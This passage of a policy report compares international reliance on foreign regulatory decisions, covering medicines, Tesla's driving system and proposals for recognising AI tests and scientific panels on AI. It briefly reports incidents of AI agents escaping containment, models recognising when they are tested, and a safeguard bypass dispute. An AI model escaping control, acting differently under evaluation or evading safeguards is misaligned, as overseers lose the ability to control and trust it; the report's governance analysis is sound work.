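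Other disagreements are more like the one over aducanumab. The FDA approved glutamine for sickle cell disease because patients taking it in a trial had fewer hospital visits for pain crises than those on placebo. The EMA's committee concluded in 2019 that the main study had not shown the drug to be effective. *New drug submissions in Canada* compared ten medicines that Canada and the EMA had both reviewed. The two authorities had considered the same information in five cases, and the outcome differed in two. The EU approved both medicines, but the companies withdrew them in Canada.

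### Why recognition worked for inspections

The EU and the United States had similar rules for manufacturing medicines in 1998, but their attempt to recognize each other's inspections failed. Recognition worked after 2017, once each side had spent years examining the other's inspectors. Similar rules were probably necessary for recognition but not sufficient.

A common dossier format also makes it easier for one regulator to rely on another's approval. Britain took over most of its medicines law from the EU, and its recognition procedure asks for dossiers in the EU format. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* quotes an industry view that applications based on approvals from outside the EU are more likely to raise questions and end up on the slower route.

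Project Orbis grew out of monthly calls that the FDA's cancer specialists had held with foreign regulators for 15 years, according to Pazdur's *Project Orbis*. The FDA and the EMA have also worked through specialist groups, known as clusters, on subjects such as cancer, children's medicines and statistics. The agencies' high rate of agreement suggests that these contacts help but does not prove it, because both agencies also apply the same ICH guidelines.

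Regulators could not do much of this without legal permission to share secrets. A full inspection report describes how a factory works, and a dossier contains unpublished trial results. The EU and the FDA have had confidentiality arrangements since 2003, and in 2017 they extended them so that the FDA could send complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. In Project Orbis, the companies give permission by letter.

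Finally, a medicine stays the same after approval unless the company applies to change it. Britain's procedure requires the product to have the same ingredients, in the same amounts and form, as the one the foreign regulator assessed. A laboratory can check this on any batch. A company that substantially changes its manufacturing process loses access to the 60-day route because the foreign assessment no longer describes quite the same product.

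### Objections to reliance

A regulator that relies on another may copy its mistakes. If a country had approved aducanumab in 2021 on the strength of the FDA's decision, it would have taken on the FDA's uncertainty, and several such approvals would have looked like independent confirmation. To guard against this, Britain's procedure excludes foreign approvals that were themselves based on another regulator's assessment, so every approval must lead back to a regulator that did a full review. Medicines with accelerated approvals must also take the longer route, where the MHRA can consult its expert commission.

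Companies may also pick the most lenient regulator. The British rules let a company choose which foreign approval to use, but it must disclose whether another listed regulator has refused the medicine or the company has withdrawn it there, and explain why. This deals with known refusals but does less about companies that never apply to a strict regulator.

Foreign regulators' decisions can be political. In May 2025 the FDA gave Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine a narrower label than it was due to receive before political officials intervened, according to Citeline. A country that relied only on the FDA would have adopted that decision along with the agency's scientific findings. The best safeguard is to accept several reference regulators, as Britain does, and to read the assessors' reports as well as the final decision.

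Reliance can also slow access, because companies wait for the first approval before they apply elsewhere. Craven (2026), in *Regulators often diverge from FDA on expedited oncology approvals*, reports that companies applied in Australia a median of 324 days after applying in the United States when Australia's eventual decision closely matched the FDA's, and 626 days after when the match was poor. Kim and colleagues attribute these gaps to the system's design, in which Australia builds on a finished FDA review. Project Orbis avoids the wait by starting reviews together. According to Citeline's *Australian Regulator On The Highs & Lows Of Project Orbis*, an Australian official said the project had exceeded expectations in bringing applications forward, but mentioned continuing problems with resources and review processes.

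An agency that stops doing full assessments may lose the staff who could spot a bad one. WHO's advice to concentrate on local tasks makes sense for a small regulator that could never assess every new medicine itself, but it is riskier for one that can. Britain and the other Orbis partners keep some of that expertise by reviewing part of the evidence themselves.

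## Recognising another country's tests and approvals of AI systems

The EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories but still approve medicines separately. Governments could likewise choose how much foreign testing and approval of AI systems to accept. They would keep nearly every decision for themselves if they accepted only a foreign laboratory's test results, but would give up most of them if they accepted a complete approval.

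| What a country accepts | Existing legal route | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | None for AI | Everything that follows from the results |
| A laboratory's competence | Accreditation | Which tests to require and what the results mean |
| An audit of the manufacturer | Single audit programme for medical devices | Whether to approve the device |
| A certificate for a product | Article 39 of the EU AI Act, for some high-risk systems | Whether to act against the product later |
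| A whole approval | EU and UN rules on vehicles | Little, unless the vehicle needs an exemption |

### Test results and laboratories

No treaty obliges a government to accept a foreign test of an AI system. The OECD's agreement on sharing chemical test data works because it has detailed test guidelines and regular laboratory inspections, and AI testing does not yet have the equivalent. A regulator can still read a foreign report and decide how much weight to give it.

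*Accreditation* has a narrower purpose, which is to establish whether a laboratory is competent to do a given kind of test. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires impartiality, trained staff, validated methods, stated uncertainties and good records. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to watch the laboratory at work and then accredits it for a list of tests. The accreditation covers only those tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water would need separate accreditation to test chatbots.

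Accreditation bodies also assess one another, and those that pass treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. For 25 years, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this arrangement for laboratories. In January 2026 it merged with its counterpart for certifiers to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation. The arrangement binds the accreditation bodies but not governments, so a regulator has to accept a foreign laboratory's report only if the law of the regulator's own country requires it.

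Accredited laboratories take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and scores each result:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / permitted standard deviation

A z-score above 3 or below −3 is a failure. Suppose an organiser had scored the 2024 trial on Llama this way, using the institutes' corrected average on school arithmetic, 95.8 per cent, as the assigned value and their spread of 0.9 points as the permitted deviation. Singapore's first result, 89.9 per cent, would have had a z-score of about −6.6, and the laboratory would have had to look for the fault.

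The method works less well for tests of dangerous abilities. Nobody knows in advance what a model can do when experts use it, so the organiser has no correct value to assign. If the organiser used the laboratories' average instead, the laboratory with the best prompts could fail because it found an ability that the others missed.

### Certificates under the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires an outside check for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, assess their own systems. Member states designate organisations called *notified bodies* to carry out the outside checks, and the certificates these bodies issue are valid throughout the EU.

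Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, an organisation outside the EU can do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation meets the requirements for European notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The agreement is the harder condition to meet. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with the United States, Japan and several other countries, but each covers only the sectors it lists. The EU's trade agreement with Britain contains no general recognition of conformity assessment, so a British organisation cannot use Article 39 until the two sides negotiate a new agreement. Without an agreement, a foreign laboratory may still be able to subcontract for a notified body, which must take full responsibility for the result.

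Article 39 does not cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, under which notified bodies issue no certificates. Instead, the Commission may test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission could consider a CAISI evaluation as evidence, but the Act has no procedure for accepting it in place of the Commission's own.

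### AI medical devices

Makers of AI medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, already benefit from a form of recognition. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditors apply ISO 13485, the standard for device makers' quality systems, along with each country's own requirements, and grade every failing from 1 to 5. Canada has required a certificate from the programme for most devices since 2019. The FDA accepts the audit report in place of its own routine inspections, but still inspects when it suspects a problem.

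The auditors can check whether the company tested each version of its software, recorded every change and followed up complaints, but they do not measure how many tumours the software misses. Regulators have good reason to judge accuracy separately, because it can vary from place to place. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning program on about 27,700 of their own hospital's patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. A country can therefore accept a foreign audit of the company with more confidence than a foreign figure for the software's accuracy.

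Device regulators also have a way to handle software that changes. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, in which it sets out what it will alter, how it will test each new version and what performance the version must reach. Updates that follow the plan need no new application. American, British and Canadian regulators published common principles for these plans in 2023, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a plan.

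### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driving system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has forced European governments to decide whether to accept another country's approval of an AI system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads while the driver watches, hands off the wheel but ready to take over.

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or component before it can be sold, and an ordinary approval from one member state is valid in all 27. United Nations vehicle regulations work similarly among the countries that apply them, which include Britain and Japan but not the United States. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) did not fit the ordinary rules. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, those rules allow hands-off assistance on motorways but require hands on the wheel elsewhere, and they don't fully apply to a system that works as one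 unit instead of several separate functions.

Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, Regulation 2018/858, covers technology that conflicts with existing rules. (It is unrelated to Article 39 of the AI Act.) The manufacturer must show through tests that its technology is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority may then grant a provisional approval, valid only on its own territory, and ask the Commission to authorise a full one. The member states vote on the authorisation in a committee, where a proposal needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Before the vote, any other state may accept the provisional approval on its own territory by notifying the authority that granted it. If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later.

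The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. The evidence included 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. When it announced the approval, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, it said only that FSD was at least as safe as the others, which is all the law requires. The weaker claim gives other governments less reason to recognise the approval quickly.

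RDW added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with "no relevant incidents", a term it did not define. That distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. About five people die per billion kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.12 deaths. Even if FSD were five times as deadly as average, the chance of no deaths over that distance would be slightly above half. To show with 95 per cent confidence that FSD's death rate is no worse than average, the cars would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death. Minor crashes are more frequent, so the monthly reports that RDW now requires from Tesla could be informative much sooner.

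In *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026), Reuters reporters examined Tesla's correspondence with several regulators and found that the company had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the review's methods. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, replied that it assesses all manufacturers independently and that contact with them is routine.

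Tesla had also sent regulators across Europe a study comparing its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving all Teslas. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the FSD cars had covered too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead counted behaviour such as honking and rare use of indicators, which the researchers considered poor signs of crash risk. RDW compared test vehicles using FSD with recent Teslas without it, so differences between drivers may also have affected its results, unless RDW corrected for them.

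### What other member states did

Lithuania was the first to accept the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group. By early October, seven states had joined the Netherlands, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic.

Their reasons had little to do with test results. Just Auto reported that an Estonian official admitted to worries about speeding but said the country had approved FSD because drivers remain responsible. Denmark's road authority also stressed that drivers are fully responsible for keeping to speed limits. That is a legal conclusion about liability, and it would be the same whether FSD were safer or more dangerous than an ordinary car.

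Finland's regulator, Traficom, had two factual questions that a test in Finnish conditions could answer. It did not dispute that FSD could reduce accidents, but it wanted to know whether a driver can take over in time. With FSD on, the driver first has to move their hands to a wheel that may be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Traficom also asked how FSD overtakes on winding, hilly roads, where its cameras cannot see far. In late June it had still not decided. Only about 6,500 cars in Finland could use FSD, so the delay affected few drivers.

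The dispute over speed was about acceptable risk. Everyone agreed that FSD let drivers set it to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 per cent, but not to go above 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. Tesla argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic and that FSD sometimes misreads the limit. A Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla made changes (Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026)).

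After negotiations, Germany's transport ministry backed approval in October with a maximum of 10 per cent above the speed limit, and said Tesla had offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). RDW approved the lower margin in early November (Afonso 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), and also approved the new name. On a road with an 80 km/h limit, a driver can now set FSD to go up to 88 km/h instead of 120. The states that accepted the approval in the spring had therefore accepted a noticeably different product.

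The committee discussed FSD in October without voting. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*, counted 12 supportive states after Italy's endorsement in November, three short of the number needed. ETSC expects a vote, possibly on 15 December (*Q&A*, 2026). A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 of the same regulation would require the Commission to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that the committee decides behind closed doors. It has also asked ministers to withhold recognition until someone other than Tesla has publicly answered ETSC's safety questions (*Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*).

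ETSC's demand is reasonable because Reuters found that other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch work. The eight national approvals are therefore not eight independent findings that FSD is safe. RDW, the Dutch regulator, says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish, and outside researchers cannot check the assessment on which the other approvals depend.

### What American regulators found

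In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates problems after the cars are sold. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with an earlier version of FSD after NHTSA raised concerns that it could break traffic laws at junctions and exceed speed limits. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into 58 reports of traffic violations, including driving through red lights. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the system defective.

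RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. Tesla does not offer Europeans its faster American driving modes, such as Mad Max. NHTSA's concerns therefore do not contradict the Dutch finding, but they do suggest what European authorities should test. Both RDW and Traficom treat the monitoring of drivers' attention as a central safeguard. In September 2026 a US congressman asked NHTSA whether that monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). A European laboratory could check this on a test track with the European software.

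### Proposals for frontier models

The most ambitious proposal, made by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, is an international AI organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports of AI products from uncertified ones, and could stop selling them the specialised chips that AI needs. Aviation works partly like this. The United Nations' aviation body audits national regulators, and the US aviation authority restricts airlines from countries whose oversight is inadequate.

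Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used nuclear power as a model to develop the idea. An international agency would certify national regimes, and only countries with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips. He expected the agency to grow out of the government testers' network and thought the scheme might take decades.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual recognition of evaluation results among the ways UK AISI and the EU's AI Office could work together. It also proposes that they develop consistent measures and agree on who evaluates which systems. Each would still separately run tests that need sensitive information or privileged access to a model. Those tests include much of the most important frontier testing, including most work on weapons.

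A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, the claim might be that a model can't help a novice build a weapon, and the case would include test results and an argument for why they support that claim. Exchanging safety cases would let authorities share reasoning as well as scores. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable templates, a tool for government assessors to check each case, and a registry where agencies could share the checked cases. A foreign regulator could then accept the evidence but reject the argument, for example because more people in its country have laboratory training.

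The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report from November 2026, sets out a more gradual route. It proposes to start with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only then to "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Researchers in Beijing wrote the report, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as one of three co-leads, and it does not represent any government's position. Its proposals are more practical than those in the conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which concentrated on a system centred on the United Nations. Under the 2026 proposals, testers would record the conditions of each test, separate a model's inherent abilities from the risk that remains with safeguards on, and test again after major updates.

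### Obstacles

Companies may replace a model soon after another country recognises its approval. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5, while Britain's fastest route for recognising a foreign medicine approval takes 60 days. Certifying a country avoids this problem because a regulator's competence lasts longer than a model. Safety cases are more vulnerable because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an outside supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the organisation that relies on it. A plan for permitted changes, like those for medical devices, would help with small updates such as a new filter. But a newly trained model may have abilities that nobody anticipated, so testers would have to start again.

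Secret test questions create a different problem, since an authority cannot check a test it is not allowed to see. Medicines agencies solved a similar problem with confidentiality agreements, but some AI test material, unlike trial results, could help someone make a weapon. A safety case could leave out the dangerous material, though its reader would then have to trust the tester's account of it. Accreditation could justify some of that trust if assessors with security clearance inspected the method and confirmed that the laboratory had followed it. For now, joint testing, as in the British and American assessment of Kimi K3, is the surest way for two governments to know how a score was produced.

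No procedure can help if a government refuses to share, as with the White House's secret testing framework and its short-lived request to keep new models from UK AISI. Trager and Belfield rely on trade penalties to get countries to join, which would work on a small country that needs foreign chips. But the United States makes most of the leading models and its companies design most of the chips, so other countries could hardly penalise it without cutting themselves off. The Chinese-led proposal asks for much less and is easier to accept, but a government could endorse all of it and still keep every important result to itself.

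Few countries have the testers that recognition would need. The World Internet Conference's report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 40 per cent (at most nine) had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had such arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The figures come from public information and do not measure the quality of the tests. Accreditation bodies would also need a validated method to assess testers against, and assessors who understand AI evaluation.

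Open-weight models are the easiest place to start, because every laboratory can test the same file without the developer granting access. Governments could agree to accept one another's automated tests of these models, provided the laboratory had passed a proficiency test and published its settings. The EU's AI Office could then use an American score for a Chinese model instead of repeating the test, and spend the time on safeguards around the closed models that Europeans use.

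## International scientific panels on AI

Under mutual recognition, one authority examines a product and others accept the result. Governments can also ask experts from many countries to assess existing research together and write a shared finding, as climate scientists and food toxicologists have done for decades. The *International AI Safety Report*, a United Nations panel and a panel attached to the European Commission all do some version of this for AI.

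### From many studies to one finding

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report. They and some other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists picks from the nominees, aiming for a spread of disciplines and regions. The authors work mainly from papers published up to a cut-off date. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 works.

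Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment (the 2021 report received 78,007), and review editors check that they do. Government delegates then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus, with the authors in the room. The authors can refuse wording that the underlying chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters without debating each sentence.

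This procedure protects against false statements better than against omissions. In 2014 delegates approving a summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Approval also makes it harder for governments to dispute the science later, though they can still refuse to build on it. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report whose summary they had approved two months earlier.

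IPCC authors also use fixed terms for how sure they are. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. They rate confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. The range in 2013 was 1.5 to 4.5°C, so readers can see that eight years of research halved its width.

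The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WHO jointly run two expert committees whose findings governments do not vote on. One evaluates pesticide residues, including glyphosate, and the other evaluates food additives, contaminants and veterinary drugs. The committees examine one substance at a time. Governments help decide which substances come first, and the organisers publish a call for data. Manufacturers supply much of the data, including full reports of unpublished studies. The scientists serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests. Some draft an evaluation before the meeting, and the whole committee then agrees on a text, which usually includes a safe daily dose.

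Regulators decide what to do with that dose. For example, the committee on veterinary drugs set a safe dose for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. In 2012, governments at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, adopted residue limits based on that dose by 69 votes to 67. The EU, which bans the drug, opposed the limits despite the committee's finding. Its food safety authority had objected that the key human study had only six volunteers, and many opponents disliked giving animals drugs to speed up growth, regardless of the safety evidence.

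### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, a year after the first, and two short updates came out between them in late 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it based on existing research.

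Specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. The countries' nominees give only technical feedback, so no government approves the text. The report makes no policy recommendations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

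Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person "about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year ago". This is more precise than most general findings about AI, but it depends on what "reliably" means. Using the same tests for both estimates, METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do tasks of about two and a quarter hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but of less than half an hour with an 80 per cent success rate.

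Unlike the IPCC, the report's summary also uses words such as "plausible" without assigning them percentages. According to the summary, for example, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. A government could reconcile almost any policy with that forecast, though it may be an honest account of what researchers know.

### The UN panel

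The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 without a vote. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for an annual report that synthesises existing research and is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The panel may also produce shorter briefs on particular themes. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's scope.

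According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 after the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though two of its 40 members are American. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

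The United Nations' scientific panel on AI first met in March and released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Its members adopted the report by "broad consensus", which means no member has to agree with every point, so a reader can't tell how many members doubted a particular sentence. Governments did not approve the text.

The panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete "has been doubling every four to seven months". The range looks narrow, but its two ends soon diverge:

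growth in a year = 2^(12 / months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks doubles every seven months, they become about 3.3 times longer in one year and about 11 times longer in two. With a doubling time of four months, the factors are 8 and 64. A government planning for 2028 would need to know which rate is closer to the truth.

The UN figure is roughly consistent with the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, since growth from under 10 minutes to half an hour in a year means doubling at least every seven and a half months. But both figures appear to come from METR, so neither independently confirms the other. The UN panel also cites that report for several claims, and Bengio co-chairs the panel.

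The UN panel also interpreted conflicting national studies. One found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent in relative terms. A Danish study found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. This is possible, but part of the gap may arise because the American figure covers only the youngest workers, while the Danish study covers a broader group. Later in the report, the panel says more cautiously that current research does not allow a clear conclusion about the shape of the effects on jobs.

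The panel presented the report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions for the meeting (United Nations, 2026). The co-chairs summarise each session, and governments do not negotiate the summaries. Before the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The panel's first comprehensive report is also due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Assembly, made up of the governments whose technology the panel assesses, may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference.

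### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Commission's panel was designed to help enforce the EU AI Act, so it can deal with particular models. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair, and Bengio is also a member.

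The panel's strongest instrument is a *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the Commission's AI Office. Members can issue one when they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. They can also issue one when a model appears to meet the legal test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). An alert therefore reports a reasoned suspicion and does not establish that the model is dangerous.

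*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, to support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request corrective measures or close the alert without acting. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the Commission "may exercise the powers" it has.

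Members can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider if a third of the panel (20 members) agrees and the information is necessary for their task. The AI Office can refuse. The Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the panel does not run tests as a body. If the Commission appoints members, it must check whether that work would compromise their other tasks on the panel.

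| Panel | Can it examine a named system? | Does it run tests? | Who must act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Only through existing research | No | Nobody |
| UN panel | Only through existing research, and not for military uses | No | Nobody |
| EU panel | Yes, if it is a general-purpose model | Not as a body, but the Commission can appoint members to do so | The AI Office must consider an alert but may close it |
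| Joint FAO/WHO committees | Yes, one substance at a time | No, they evaluate other people's studies | Nobody directly, though governments base food limits on them |

No court has to follow these panels, but a judge can use general research as background. The Munich judges who found that GPT-4 contained song lyrics, for example, noted that researchers already knew that models can contain training data, but they relied on GEMA's tests to decide whether GPT-4 did.

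In autumn 2026 the EU panel worked on its first case, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the EU's enforcement. After a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which AI agents escaped control, members contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions as covering every case in which a model broke out of containment, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It mentions no qualified alert. The panel had not published a report by then, and on 23 November its members were still discussing the scope of their initial work.

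### Speed, politics and company data

Critics often call scientific panels slow. The IPCC's last full round of reports took from 2015 to 2023, while a company may release several generations of AI models in one year. The UN panel produced its first report in about three months, with more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. It saved time partly by leaving wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards, whereas IPCC reports go through two rounds of outside review before publication. Short briefs and updates can be faster, but they give reviewers less time to catch mistakes.

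Governments take part in drafting IPCC reports but not the AI panels' reports, which leaves them less committed to the AI panels' findings. The United States, home to most leading AI developers, has said that it won't hand authority over AI to international bodies, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The UN panel can't regulate anyone, but a government that rejected its creation can easily ignore its findings. Britain, which voted for the panel, asked its members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. This modest step would make the phrase "broad consensus" easier to interpret.

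The dependence on company data is harder to fix. The UN panel wrote that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Bengio and colleagues give the example of several companies that added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies chose the tests and decided when to stop, so a panel's summary of the results depends on those choices.

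The EU panel can ask for more, but European enforcement has a similar weakness. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that terms such as "safe" and "frontier" still depend partly on the providers' own criteria, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make these criteria visible without dictating them. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders in November 2026 that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

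The food committees can also rely heavily on company studies because those studies mostly follow common test guidelines, inspectors can audit the laboratories, and the committees can read the full reports. Company data would be a much smaller problem for the AI panels under similar conditions, so the proposal to verify providers' claims would help the panels more than adding members or meetings.

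The findings are general partly by design. The UN panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Because this is true of every current agent, it gives regulators good reason to reject any developer's safety argument that rests only on an agent's instructions, though it can't help a buyer choose between two agents.

### Disputes about a single product

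According to both published AI reports, some models can recognise when they are being tested. Many teams have studied this in different models, and government testers saw signs of it in their joint exercises. The conclusion does not depend on one version of one product, and anyone can read the studies without a company's permission. A panel can therefore settle such a question by collecting and comparing existing evidence. If one study is wrong, the others may still support the finding.

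The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had almost none of these features. The evidence on what attackers could gain from the bypass was mainly Amazon's unpublished report and Anthropic's repetition of the tests, so writers tasked with synthesising research would have had almost no material.

The panels would also have been too late. The export controls on the model lasted only from 12 to 30 June. The UN panel's report came out on 1 July, after about three months of work, and the *International AI Safety Report* had appeared four months before the dispute. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Even if they had already been in force and the EU panel had sent a complete alert on the first day, the AI Office would have had until 26 June just to decide whether to investigate. It would then have needed documents and access from Anthropic, and testers. By the time it had an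 answer, the company would have replaced the safeguards in question.

The joint FAO/WHO committees evaluate individual products, and they can take years because the product does not change in the meantime. Their experts evaluated glyphosate in 1986 and again in 2016, and the molecule was the same both times. Among AI systems, open-weight models come closest to this. If the Commission appointed an EU panel member to evaluate one, the findings would still describe the same model a year later.

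General questions can also stay open when the evidence is thin or secret. The UN panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including the misuse of AI for biological weapons by private groups. Much of the relevant testing is confidential, and the panel's mandate excludes military aspects of the subject. More time would not help the panel much unless governments and companies published more of their measurements.

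## Standards bodies and the trade rules behind them

Agreed test methods for AI, like those the food committees rely on, would most likely come from a standards body, an organisation that publishes technical rules for products, tests and management. Companies are free to ignore its standards, but laws and trade agreements can put those that do at a disadvantage.

### How countries vote on a standard

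The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. They run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which set up a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. ISO lists the American standards institute, ANSI, as the subcommittee's secretariat.

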